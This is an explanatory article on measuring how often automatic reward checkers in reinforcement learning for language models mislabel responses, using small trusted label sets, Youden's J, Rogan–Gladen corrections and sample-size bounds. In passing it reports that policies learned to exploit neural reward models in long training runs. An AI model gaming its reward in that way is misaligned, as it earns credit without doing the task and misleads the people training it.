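# Estimating the error rates of an automatic reward from a small set of clean labels

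## Automatic rewards, their two kinds of error, and the clean set

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using scores from software rather than from people. The model answers the same question several times, a checking program marks each response 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the responses that scored 1 more probable. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. But the checking program fails some correct responses and passes some incorrect ones, and the model learns from the wrong marks as readily as from the right ones. One remedy, which goes back to medical statistics, is to count how often the checking program is wrong on a small set of responses whose correctness is already known, then use the resulting error rates to adjust the reward for other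 responses.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of such mistakes, traces the term RLVR to a training recipe called Tülu 3. It traces the method's popularity to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning model. DeepSeek trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

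### The training loop

The policy is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a question, and training changes those probabilities. The verifier is whatever scores the responses. In each training step, the algorithm draws a question, samples a group of responses from the current policy, and passes each one to the verifier, which returns a reward of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes each response's advantage, which is how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Finally, it adjusts the model's weights to make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

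DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes the advantage of response i as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s

where rᵢ is the response's reward, m is the mean reward of the group and s is the group's standard deviation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), which leaves out the division:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − m

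Suppose the verifier accepts 2 of 8 responses. The mean is 0.25, so Dr. GRPO gives the accepted responses an advantage of +0.75 and the rejected ones −0.25. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, about 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. If the verifier accepts only 1 of 8, the accepted response gets +0.875 from Dr. GRPO and +2.65 from GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore gives extra weight to questions that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves, which Liu and colleagues consider a bias. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that without this division, hard questions with rare successes count for less, and the policy may have the most to learn from those. Under either method, a group in which every response gets the same mark has advantages of zero and contributes nothing.

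Each response's reward is compared with the group's average, so one wrong reward affects every response in the group. Suppose 2 of 8 responses are correct and the verifier rejects one of them. Under Dr. GRPO, that response gets an advantage of −0.125 instead of +0.75, and training pushes the policy away from it as strongly as from each of the six wrong ones. The reverse error can be worse. If all 8 responses are wrong, the group should contribute nothing to training, but if the verifier accepts one, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight.

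Many versions of the method also include a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. Liu and colleagues leave it out, reasoning that the penalty is meant to keep the policy where a learned reward is accurate, and that a rule-based verifier makes this unnecessary. That is fair if the rules are right, but it shows how easily a design can come to depend on an exact verifier.

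### Verifiers

Gupta and Joshi sort verifiers by how they check a response. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with a reference. Execution-based checkers run the response, usually a program, against a set of tests. Model-based verifiers are language models that judge a response against a reference. Large projects often mix these types. For example, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) uses exact string matching for one question-answering dataset, test cases for programs, and a small Llama model that answers "YES" or "NO" for trivia and science questions. For mathematics, it uses Math-Verify, a package that recognises equivalent expressions.

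A reward model can also provide the automatic reward. Developers train this neural network on human preferences or labels to score each response, and a cut-off turns the score into 1 or 0. For open-ended tasks such as writing advice, which have no reference answer, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rewards from rubrics, in which an AI judge assesses a list of separate criteria and the system combines the results into one number. These rewards are not binary, so the two error rates defined below need some adaptation to fit them.

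The usual advice is to compute the reward with a program wherever the task allows it. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that a program needs almost no compute, returns the same score every time and is unaffected by flattery. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the team avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies learn to exploit them in long runs, and used them only for general qualities such as helpfulness. But a consistent program isn't necessarily accurate, and if it rejects a particular correct answer, it will reject that answer every time.

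### False positives, false negatives and J

The true reward, r*, is 1 if a response is correct and 0 if it is not, regardless of the verifier's output. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that marks 12/36 as wrong because its answer key has 1/3. A false positive is an incorrect response that the verifier accepts. For example, a task might ask for a program that finds the largest number in a list. A faulty program starts with zero as its best guess and replaces it whenever it finds a larger number. On a list of negative numbers, it returns zero, which isn't in the list. If every test uses positive numbers, the program passes them all.

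Someone has to decide what counts as "correct" before measuring anything. Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer cares about valid reasoning and not just the final answer, a right answer reached through faulty steps is also a false positive.

Now suppose someone collects 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses and runs the verifier on all of them:

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
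|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses | 68 | 32 | 100 |
| Incorrect responses | 22 | 78 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

The false negative rate, ρ⁻, is the share of correct responses that the verifier rejects, here 32/100 = 0.32. The false positive rate, ρ⁺, is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts, here 22/100 = 0.22. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) measured similar rates, 0.324 and 0.216, for a publicly available reward model on school mathematics problems. A second reward model in the same study had rates of 0.392 and 0.020, so it rejected about two in five correct answers but accepted very few incorrect ones, a difference that a single accuracy figure would not show.

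From the two rates comes a third number, which medical statisticians know as Youden's J:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

In the table J is 1 − 0.22 − 0.32 = 0.46. The reason it matters is easiest to see from average rewards. A correct response earns 0.68 on average and an incorrect one earns 0.22, and the gap between them is 0.46. With a perfect verifier the gap would be 1. If errors depend only on whether a response is correct, one line covers both cases:

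average observed reward = ρ⁺ + J × r*

The constant ρ⁺ goes to every response alike, so it vanishes when the algorithm subtracts the group mean, and what remains is the true signal multiplied by J. Take a large group in which half the responses are correct. With true rewards, Dr. GRPO would give +0.5 to the correct ones and −0.5 to the others. With this verifier the group mean is 0.45, and the average advantages come out at +0.23 and −0.23, which is 0.46 times what they should be. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation brings in a further factor.)

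At J = 0, the verifier accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often, so its marks carry no information about correctness. When J is below zero, it accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of training with noisy verifiers, recommends measuring J early, because more computing power will not fix a run where J is zero or below and may make the policy worse.

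One error rate is measured over the correct responses and the other over the incorrect ones. The share of accepted responses that are wrong is easy to confuse with these rates, but it also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all responses that are correct. In the table, 22 of the 90 accepted responses are wrong, or about 24%. If the same verifier scored 200 responses to much harder questions, of which only 20 were correct, it would accept about 14 correct responses and 40 incorrect ones. About three quarters of the accepted responses would then be wrong, even though neither error rate had changed.

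### The clean set

Filling in such a table requires responses with both a verifier's verdict and a trusted label. A small collection of these is called a clean set. The trusted labels can come from people, as in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), which scores mathematics verifiers against human-adjudicated labels. They can also come from an exact answer key for questions with a definite answer, or, for programs, from a much fuller test suite than the one that gives the reward. Another method is to rewrite a reference answer into a form that is certainly equivalent, so the rewrite is known to be correct. Any verifier that rejects it has made a false negative, which is the only kind of error this method can reveal. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) audits mathematics checkers this way, without human judges.

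All of these are trusted only to some degree. Gupta and Joshi report a comparison on short Python tasks in which the original tests passed about 15% of the sampled programs that the extended tests did not pass. On inspection, only about half of the programs in that 15% were wrong, so treating the extended tests as the truth would have considerably overstated the false positive rate.

El Mansouri and colleagues built their clean set from GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems in school arithmetic with known solutions. They set aside 20% of these, about 1,494, and altered the numbers in half of the solutions to make them wrong, which left 747 correct and 747 incorrect examples. They then ran the reward model on each half to estimate the two error rates. The even split is deliberate, since ρ⁻ can only be estimated from correct responses and ρ⁺ only from incorrect ones. On the remaining problems,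 they trained with the reward model's marks alone, as they would have to without an answer key. However, the incorrect examples are altered solutions, and the reward model's error rate may be quite different on mistakes a policy makes by itself.

Labeling every response by hand instead of using a verifier is impractical, mainly because there are too many. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's training used 32 questions a step with 16 responses each, over 10,400 steps, which is about 5.3 million responses. At a minute each, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 44 years to label them all, compared with a little over 8 hours for 500 responses. Nor could anyone label them in advance, because the policy writes new responses at every step. A clean set can be much smaller because it is used only to estimate two proportions. As in an opinion poll, the precision of those estimates depends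 on how many cases are examined and hardly at all on how many are not.

### From disease prevalence to language models

The idea predates language models by several decades. Rogan and Gladen, in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and gave a formula that corrects it using the test's error rates. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply it to a survey of pregnant women in East Africa in which 5.3% tested positive for HIV. A separate validation study, the medical counterpart of a clean set, supplies the error rates, and the corrected estimate is 2.4%. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, applied similar reasoning to machine learning from mislabelled examples.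 They showed that if we know how often each class gets the wrong label, we can modify a training objective so that its average over the random mislabelling equals the objective on clean labels. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, which first appeared in 2018, extended the correction to reinforcement learning and tested it on Atari games, among other tasks. They had no clean set, so they estimated the error rates from repeated noisy rewards for the same situation. In October 2025, Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri and colleagues each added corrections of this kind to GRPO training of language models. One of these, the backward correction, rescales each observed reward so that its average equals the true reward. In all this work the correction divides by J, though the notation varies. Rogan and Gladen argued that a procedure with J at or below zero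 should not be called a test.

Dividing by J is simple once the error rates ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are known. The difficulty is estimating them. How precisely can a few hundred clean labels estimate these rates? What must be true of the verifier's errors, and of the clean set, for two fixed rates to describe those errors? How do wrong estimates affect a policy trained on the corrected reward?

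## Estimating the two rates, and how many labels it takes

To estimate ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ from a clean set, the developer counts the verifier's errors, as in the earlier table, and divides those on the C correct responses by C and those on the W wrong responses by W. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same fractions. Because the clean set is a sample, another of the same size would give somewhat different fractions, and the size of the difference depends mostly on C and W.

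### Intervals for a rate

If the labelled responses are independent random draws, the number of errors among m of them follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of an estimated rate, its typical distance from the true rate, is

√(ρ(1 − ρ) / m)

and a 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side. Intervals built this way contain the true rate in about 95% of samples. (Several responses to the same question often share an error, in which case a clean set holds less information than its size suggests.)

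In the earlier example, the verifier rejected 32 of 100 correct responses and accepted 22 of 100 wrong ones. The formula gives ρ⁻ = 0.32 ± 0.09 and ρ⁺ = 0.22 ± 0.08. The two estimates come from different responses, so their squared standard errors add, and J = 0.46 ± 0.12. Halving that margin would take four times as many labels.

The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If the verifier accepts none of 20 wrong responses, the estimated error rate and its standard error are both 0, so the interval has no width. A better method is to find which error rates could plausibly have produced no errors. If the true rate is ρ, the chance of seeing no errors in m wrong responses is (1 − ρ)^m, which falls to 5% when ρ is about 3/m. Zero errors in 20 responses is therefore consistent with a rate as high as about 15%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 responses with no errors.

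Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a more general repair. They add one imaginary acceptance and one imaginary rejection to each class before computing anything. Zero acceptances out of 20 becomes 1 out of 22, or 4.5%, and the interval reaches up to about 13%. With hundreds of labels, the additions make almost no difference.

Another option is the Wilson interval, which contains every rate under which the observed count would be unsurprising. *When AI Becomes Routine* (2026), a study of Korean commentary on the board game Go, reports both a Wilson interval and a bootstrap interval. A bootstrap resamples the data many times, with replacement, and records how much the result varies. A check of 255 items for missed cases found 3, a miss rate of 1.2%. The Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 3.4% and the bootstrap interval from 0 to 2.7%.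 The bootstrap interval reaches 0 because some of the resamples contain none of the three misses. Since a true rate of 0 is impossible once a miss has been found, the Wilson interval is safer for rare errors.

### Each class needs its own labels

The total number of labels is a poor guide to precision. Suppose a developer labels 200 random responses to hard questions and only 10% are correct. With the same error rates as before, the estimate of ρ⁺ comes from the 180 incorrect responses and has a margin of ±0.06. The estimate of ρ⁻ comes from the 20 correct ones and has a margin of ±0.20. J then has a margin of ±0.21, compared with ±0.12 for 100 responses of each kind. Getting 100 correct responses by random sampling would require labelling about 1,000 responses.

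The estimate of J is most precise when the number of labels in each class is proportional to √(ρ(1 − ρ)), which is largest when ρ is one half. For the reward model with ρ⁻ = 0.392 and ρ⁺ = 0.020, that would mean labeling about 3.5 correct responses for every wrong one. With 1,494 labels, this would reduce the margin on J from ±0.036 with an even split to ±0.032. The gain is small, so an even split is a sensible default.

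### How many labels

El Mansouri and colleagues derive a number of labels that guarantees a chosen precision. Let δ be the relative error in J that the developer will tolerate, η the tolerable chance of a larger one, and m the number of labels in the smaller class. The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often an average of m independent values between 0 and 1 strays from its expected value. For either error rate,

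Pr(|estimated ρ − ρ| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

There are two rates, so the chance that at least one of them is off by t or more is at most 4 exp(−2mt²). If neither is, the estimate of J is off by less than 2t. Setting 2t equal to δJ turns the chance of failure into 4 exp(−mδ²J²/2), and requiring this to be no more than η gives

m ≥ 2 log(4/η) / (δ²J²)

per class, where log is the natural logarithm.

For the reward model with ρ⁺ = 0.216 and ρ⁻ = 0.324, J is 0.46. At 95% confidence, η is 0.05, so 2 log(4/η) is 8.76. Estimating J to within 10% then requires 8.76 / (0.01 × 0.2116), or about 4,142 labels per class.

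The normal approximation, which is the same calculation as the ±1.96 standard errors above, gives a much smaller number:

m = 1.96² × [ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺) + ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)] / (δJ)²

For the same reward model and the same 10%, the bound requires about 705 labels per class. This is more than the normal approximation requires, partly because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any error rate, including one half, where the variance is greatest. The proof also adds the two errors as if both were at their worst in the same direction, though in practice they often partly cancel. The rest of the difference arises because the inequality bounds the probability of rare large deviations more loosely. With hundreds of labels per class and error rates well away from 0 and 1, the normal approximation gives the more realistic number. The bound is useful as a guarantee, but a labelling budget based on it would probably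 pay for more labels than needed.

With the 747 labels per class in the study's clean set, the bound gives a margin of ±0.108 on J, or 23.5% of its value. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that the set is large enough for the accuracy their theory predicts, but that accuracy is modest. The normal approximation gives a margin of about ±0.045, or 10%, so their estimate was probably considerably more accurate than the bound implies.

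Because J² is in the denominator, a bad verifier requires many more labels than a good one. Besides the two mathematics reward models described earlier, El Mansouri and colleagues measured a reward model on programming. The label counts below are based on the error rates of all three.

| Reward model's task | ρ⁺ | ρ⁻ | J | Labels per class for ±10% of J (bound) | Labels per class for ±10% of J (normal approximation) |
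|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.020 | 0.392 | 0.588 | 2,535 | 287 |
| Mathematics | 0.216 | 0.324 | 0.460 | 4,142 | 705 |
| Programming | 0.530 | 0.233 | 0.237 | 15,603 | 2,926 |

A developer doesn't know J beforehand, so the calculation needs a rough value from a pilot sample. Stopping at the pilot is risky. With 50 labels per class and a true J of 0.46, the margin is about ±0.17, so the estimate could easily fall anywhere from 0.29 to 0.63. The backward correction divides by J, so it could multiply rewards by anything from 1.6 to 3.5 when the right factor is 2.2.

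### Averaging probabilities instead of counting

An older method is meant to get more out of each trusted label. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018), in *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, trained image and text classifiers on data with many wrong labels plus a small trusted set. In their method, Gold Loss Correction, they first trained a classifier on the noisy labels to predict the probability of each noisy label for a given example. They then ran it on all the trusted examples of one class, say cats, and averaged the predictions. If the average probability of "dog" was 0.3, they estimated that the noisy source labels 30% of cats as dogs. They repeated this for every class and used the resulting table of error rates to train a second, corrected classifier.

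They couldn't count the mistakes directly because their trusted examples had no noisy labels to compare with. The closest alternative was to tally the classifier's single most likely label for each trusted example, and they compared this with averaging the classifier's probabilities. Averaging did better, and its advantage was largest where trusted examples were scarce relative to the number of rates. On CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 training photographs in 100 classes, a trusted share of 5% leaves about 25 photographs per class to estimate a row of 100 probabilities. Across all the CIFAR-100 settings, the average error was 30.2% with averaging and 37.5% with tallying.

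On two sets of film reviews, where the only labels are positive and negative, the gap was far smaller, at 23.3% against 24.4% on one and 22.0% against 22.5% on the other. A verifier's errors also involve only two classes. A developer can run the verifier on every response in the clean set and count its actual verdicts, and a rule-based checker that always returns the same answer for the same response has no probabilities to average. This probably explains why recent work on verifiers went back to counting.

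### Which responses to label

Sampling by true label gives the two rates directly, but it requires knowing which responses are correct before choosing them. *Where the Verifier Fails* meets this requirement for correct responses by using rewritten reference answers. The audit also describes how to produce answers known to be wrong, by changing a reference answer's meaning. A verifier that accepts one of these has made a false positive.

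Forward correction, one of the two methods that Cai and colleagues derived, uses only the false negative rate, so a developer who plans to use it can devote all the clean labels to correct responses. If ρ⁻ = 0.324, about 337 correct responses are enough to estimate it with a margin of ±0.05.

Because the verifier's verdicts require no human labeling, developers can sample by verdict instead. Many who suspect that a verifier is too strict take a sample of rejected responses and check how many were correct. This estimates the share of rejections that are wrong, whereas the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that are rejected. Converting one to the other takes Bayes' rule, which also requires information about the accepted responses.

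Suppose the verifier rejects 40% of responses and rechecking shows that 20% of those were correct. Suppose also that 95% of the accepted responses are correct. Out of every 100 responses:

- 40 are rejected, of which 8 are correct and 32 are wrong.
- 60 are accepted, of which 57 are correct and 3 are wrong.

The verifier rejects 8 of the 65 correct responses, so ρ⁻ = 0.08/0.65 = 12.3%. Using the 20% as the false negative rate would overstate it by more than half. The verifier accepts 3 of the 35 wrong responses, so ρ⁺ = 0.03/0.35 = 8.6%.

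If the developer had rechecked only the rejections, the 95% of accepted responses assumed correct would be a guess. A bad guess would have a limited effect on ρ⁻, which would be 14.3% if only 80% of accepted responses were correct. But ρ⁺ would rise from 8.6% to 27.3%. A developer who rechecks only rejections can learn that a verifier is too strict, but not whether it is also too lenient.

Labelling some accepted and some rejected responses solves this. With 100 of each in the example above, the margins would be about ±0.04 on ρ⁻ and ±0.07 on ρ⁺, comparable to those from sampling 100 responses from each true class. The developer must then weight the two groups by how common they are. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) uses this method with an AI judge that decided whether films, toys and local businesses recommended by language models existed in a given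 catalogue. From 1,200 recommendations, Ravikumar drew a sample by the judge's verdict and labelled 201 items by hand. Of the labelled items, 64.2% were in the catalogue, but after weighting to match the original 1,200 the figure was 78.9%.

The same study shows how a verifier can contaminate its own clean set. To decide whether an item existed, the annotator looked through a short list of similar catalogue entries. In an early round, the verifier being tested supplied that list, so any entry it failed to find was also missing from the list, and the annotator could not catch the mistake. The verifier appeared to miss nothing in the catalogue where it actually erred most. Ravikumar discarded those labels and started again with lists from a separate index.

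### From error rates to accuracy

The two rates also make it possible to estimate the base rate, or equivalently a policy's accuracy, from verdicts alone. Let a be the share of responses that the verifier accepts and b the share that are really correct. Averaging the earlier formula for the observed reward over many responses gives a = ρ⁺ + J × b, and solving for b gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

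b = (a − ρ⁺) / J

This estimate equals the mean reward after applying the backward correction to every reward in the collection. If the verifier in the 100-and-100 example accepts 45% of a large batch, the estimated accuracy is (0.45 − 0.22)/0.46 = 50%. The estimator's behaviour is a good guide to what can be estimated from a small clean set.

Lee and colleagues apply it to benchmarks in which an AI judge marks the answers. They point out that the uncorrected acceptance share is too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. For a judge with ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, the share equals the true accuracy only when that accuracy is 75%. If a model were right 20% of the time, this judge would accept 42% of its answers.

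The variance of the corrected estimate, for n unlabelled responses, is approximately

[ a(1 − a)/n + (1 − b)² ρ⁺(1 − ρ⁺)/W + b² ρ⁻(1 − ρ⁻)/C ] / J²

The term with n comes from the unlabelled responses, and developers can make it as small as they like by running the verifier on more responses. The other two terms come from the clean set, so more unlabelled data does not reduce them. In the example above, with 100 labels per class and a very large batch, the estimated accuracy is 50% ± 13 points. Lee and colleagues build their 95% interval from this formula with the adjusted counts described earlier, shifting its centre slightly and cutting it off at 0 and 1.

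The formula also shows where to spend labels. If most responses are wrong, (1 − b)² is large and uncertainty about ρ⁺ dominates, so the clean set should contain more wrong responses. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for a fixed budget:

W / C ≈ (1/a − 1) × √(ρ⁺/ρ⁻)

They suggest starting with a pilot of about 10 labels per class, since the developer doesn't yet know the rates, and then using the pilot's rates to divide up the remaining labels. For the judge with ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.1, an acceptance share of 50% and a budget of 200, the rule assigns 127 labels to wrong responses and 73 to correct ones. By the variance formula, that shortens the interval for accuracy from about 0.21 to 0.19. The rule's split differs from the exact optimum, which is about 151 and 49 here, because its derivation assumes that both error rates are close to zero. The optimal split would only shorten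 the interval to 0.187.

The rule suits training less well because it minimises uncertainty about accuracy, whereas correcting a reward relies on an estimate of J. With the same judge and an acceptance share of 80%, the rule puts 140 of 200 labels on correct responses, and the margin on J grows from ±0.107 under an even split to ±0.126. A developer who wants a clean set for correcting rewards should ignore the acceptance share and stay close to an even split.

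Lee and colleagues tested their interval in a simulation with that judge, using 1,000 unlabelled responses, 200 labelled ones and 21 values of true accuracy from 0 to 1. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time at every value. The interval around the uncorrected share almost never did, except at a few values near the crossover.

They also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated the win rates of six models, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a random 10% of the comparisons. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but their average lengths ranged from 0.18 to 0.27. An interval from 0.40 to 0.65, for example, doesn't show whether a model wins more often than it loses.

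### Is there a more efficient estimator?

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Rogan–Gladen wastes labels because it uses the clean set only to measure the judge's errors. If the clean set is a random sample, its true labels are also direct evidence about accuracy, and prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses this evidence. PPI takes the share of unlabelled responses that the judge accepts, then adds the average of the true label minus the verdict in the clean set. Unlike Rogan–Gladen, it does not divide by J. A refinement, PPI++, tunes how much weight the judge's verdicts get.

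Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. PPI++ has a smaller variance still, and with yes-or-no labels it reaches the smallest variance possible. Maximum likelihood, which fits the accuracy and both error rates together using all the data, also reaches this minimum. In simulations with 20, 100 or 200 labels out of 2,000 responses, the methods differed most for weak judges. When the judge was right 60% of the time on each class, which makes J 0.2, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about 10 times as wide as those of PPI++.

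Chen and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, with 41 to 49 labels each. Rogan–Gladen's 90% intervals had average widths of 0.76 to 0.96 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 to 0.30 for the three best methods. Lee and colleagues' result on the same website was much better, but Chen and colleagues' judges were very poor at the task. In the worst cases the estimate of J was 0.14, with a margin of about ±0.27 because there were so few labels. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so it can't give a useful answer when J might be zero.

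Rogan–Gladen, or a reward correction built on the same division, is useful when the clean set and the responses it will be applied to have different base rates. PPI requires those rates to be equal. Deliberately splitting the clean set evenly between correct and incorrect responses breaks that condition, and so does training as the policy improves. Lee and colleagues simulated this by holding the accuracy of the unlabelled responses at 50% while varying that of the clean set from 25% to 75%. Rogan–Gladen remained unbiased throughout, while PPI and the other alternatives were biased whenever the two accuracies differed. The simulation kept the judge's error rates the same in both sets, which Rogan–Gladen requires instead of equal base rates.

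A reward correction also needs the error rates, which maximum likelihood estimates but PPI doesn't. A developer with a random clean set could therefore use maximum likelihood to get some extra information from the unlabelled verdicts.

The judge may not be worth using to measure accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared their method with averaging the human labels. When the two error rates are equal, the judge can help only if J is above about 0.71, and even then only for accuracies around the middle of the range. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark. Training can't rely on human labels alone, because people can't label every response.

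### Two small clean sets

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, studied whether AI and human reviewers of scientific papers raise the same criticisms. They had 65,704 pairs of criticisms, so they used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the two in each pair made the same point, and measured its errors on 164 pairs with human labels. It recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so ρ⁻ = 12.9%, ρ⁺ = 3.2% and J = 0.84. These values are much better than those of most of the reward models above.

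For two human reviewers of the same paper, the judge called 6.0% of pairs similar. The correction lowers this to 3.4%. Kim and colleagues computed a 95% interval of 0 to 7.7% using a bootstrap of 10,000 rounds. Each round resampled the 82 papers and drew new values for the two error rates from binomial distributions, so the interval includes uncertainty about both the judge and the papers.

Much of that width comes from the estimate of ρ⁺, which is 3 out of 94 pairs, with a Wilson interval of 1.1% to 9.0%. If the true rate were 1.1%, the corrected share would be about 5.7%. If it were above 6.0%, the corrected share would be negative, and Kim and colleagues replace negative values with zero. For pairs from different AI reviewers, the judge called 20.7% similar. The correction barely changes that figure (20.9%), and the interval of 16.2% to 25.4% is narrower relative to the estimate. A clean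 set of this size is good enough for common events, but for rare ones the false positives can outnumber the real cases.

In Ravikumar's study of recommendations, the Rogan–Gladen correction failed. For films, the judge classified between 0.6% and 2.7% of recommended titles as missing from the catalogue, depending on the language model. The hand-labelled sample included only three films that really were missing, and the corrected missing rate was below zero for three of the four models.

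Ravikumar attributes this to the three labels for missing films, but the published error figures suggest that the cause is the judge's error rate on films in the catalogue. They imply that the judge wrongly reported one of those 40 films as missing, an error rate of 2.5%. Three of the four reported rates (0.6%, 1.2% and 2.0%) are lower than that. Subtracting 2.5% makes them negative regardless of how the judge handles films that really are missing, so more labels for those films would not have changed the sign. Ravikumar kept the uncorrected rates as the main result.

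## The assumptions behind the estimate

More labels narrow the intervals around ρ⁺ and ρ⁻, but they don't help if the clean set measures the wrong thing. Write v for the verifier's verdict (1 for accept, 0 for reject) and y for the trusted label. Correcting rewards with two rates from a clean set then takes six assumptions:

- The trusted labels are right: y = r* for every response in the clean set.
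- Errors are class-conditional: Pr(v | r*, question, response) = Pr(v | r*).
- The rates carry over: Pr(v | r*) is the same in the clean set as on the policy's outputs during training.
- The verifier is better than chance: J > 0.
- The labelled responses are independent draws.
- The verifier stays fixed, including any prompt and cut-off, and nobody chose these using the same labels.

### Why verdicts alone are not enough

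Verdicts take almost no effort to collect, but they are not enough to estimate the error rates, because the acceptance share, a = ρ⁺ + J × b, is one equation with three unknowns. An acceptance share of 45% could come from a verifier with ρ⁺ = 0.22 and ρ⁻ = 0.32 and a policy that is right half the time, or from a perfect verifier and a policy that is right 45% of the time. Collecting more verdicts would measure the acceptance share more precisely but would not distinguish between these cases.

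Researchers who train classifiers on mislabelled data have the same problem and have found substitutes for clean labels. One is the anchor point, which *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines as an example that belongs to a particular class with probability equal or close to one. For a verifier, an anchor point could be a question that the policy never solves. Every acceptance is then a false positive, so the share of answers the verifier accepts is ρ⁺. On a question that the policy always solves, that share is 1 − ρ⁻.

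Without trusted labels, nobody knows which questions are anchor points. The usual method is to pick the examples with the most extreme noisy labels, here the questions with the lowest and highest acceptance shares. If the policy solves the lowest one 10% of the time and the highest one 90% of the time, the estimates would be ρ⁺ = 0.27 and ρ⁻ = 0.37 instead of 0.22 and 0.32, and J would be 0.37 instead of 0.46. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves that a weaker condition is enough, which is that the true class probabilities are "sufficiently scattered". But with only two classes, this condition amounts to having an anchor point in each class, so it is no easier for a verifier to meet.

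Another substitute is to have several noisy labels for each example. *InstanT* (2023) reproduces a proof that two are not enough to identify the rates, and *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that three are, if their errors are independent given the true class. With three such verdicts per response, the chance that any k of them are all acceptances is

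b(1 − ρ⁻)^k + (1 − b)(ρ⁺)^k

Setting k to 1, 2 and 3 gives three equations for the three unknowns. In *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zhu, Song and Liu (2021) need only one label per example because they also use the labels of its two nearest neighbours. They assume clusterability, meaning that an example and its nearest neighbours have the same true class, and prove that the solution is then unique if the labels are better than chance. The assumption is plausible for photographs of cats but less so for mathematics, where a correct solution and a copy with one wrong sign are close neighbours.

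Independence is also a strong assumption. A rule-based checker run three times on the same response gives the same verdict each time, so the equations give ρ⁺ = ρ⁻ = 0, as if the checker were perfect. Three AI judges that tend to make the same mistakes would also make the estimated error rates too low, though by less. A developer could test these conditions only with trusted labels, and those labels would give the error rates directly.

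### Mistakes in the trusted labels

Suppose a clean set contains 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect responses, and the annotators mislabel 5% of each kind at random. The verifier's real false positive rate, ρ⁺, is 2%, and its real false negative rate, ρ⁻, is 10%. The 1,000 responses labelled incorrect then consist of 950 incorrect ones, of which the verifier accepts 19, and 50 correct ones, of which it accepts 45. The apparent false positive rate is 64/1,000, or 6.4%, more than three times the real one. The apparent false negative rate is 14.4%.

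In general, let α be the share of responses labelled incorrect that are really correct, and β the share labelled correct that are really incorrect. If the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the verifier's, then

apparent ρ⁺ = ρ⁺ + αJ

apparent ρ⁻ = ρ⁻ + βJ

apparent J = (1 − α − β)J

Random labelling mistakes therefore make a verifier look worse than it is. In the example, the estimate of J falls from 0.88 to 0.79, so the backward correction would make rewards 11% too large. The absolute error is greatest for good verifiers, and the relative error is greatest for small rates. With labels that are wrong 5% of the time, nobody can show that a good verifier's false positive rate is below 1%.

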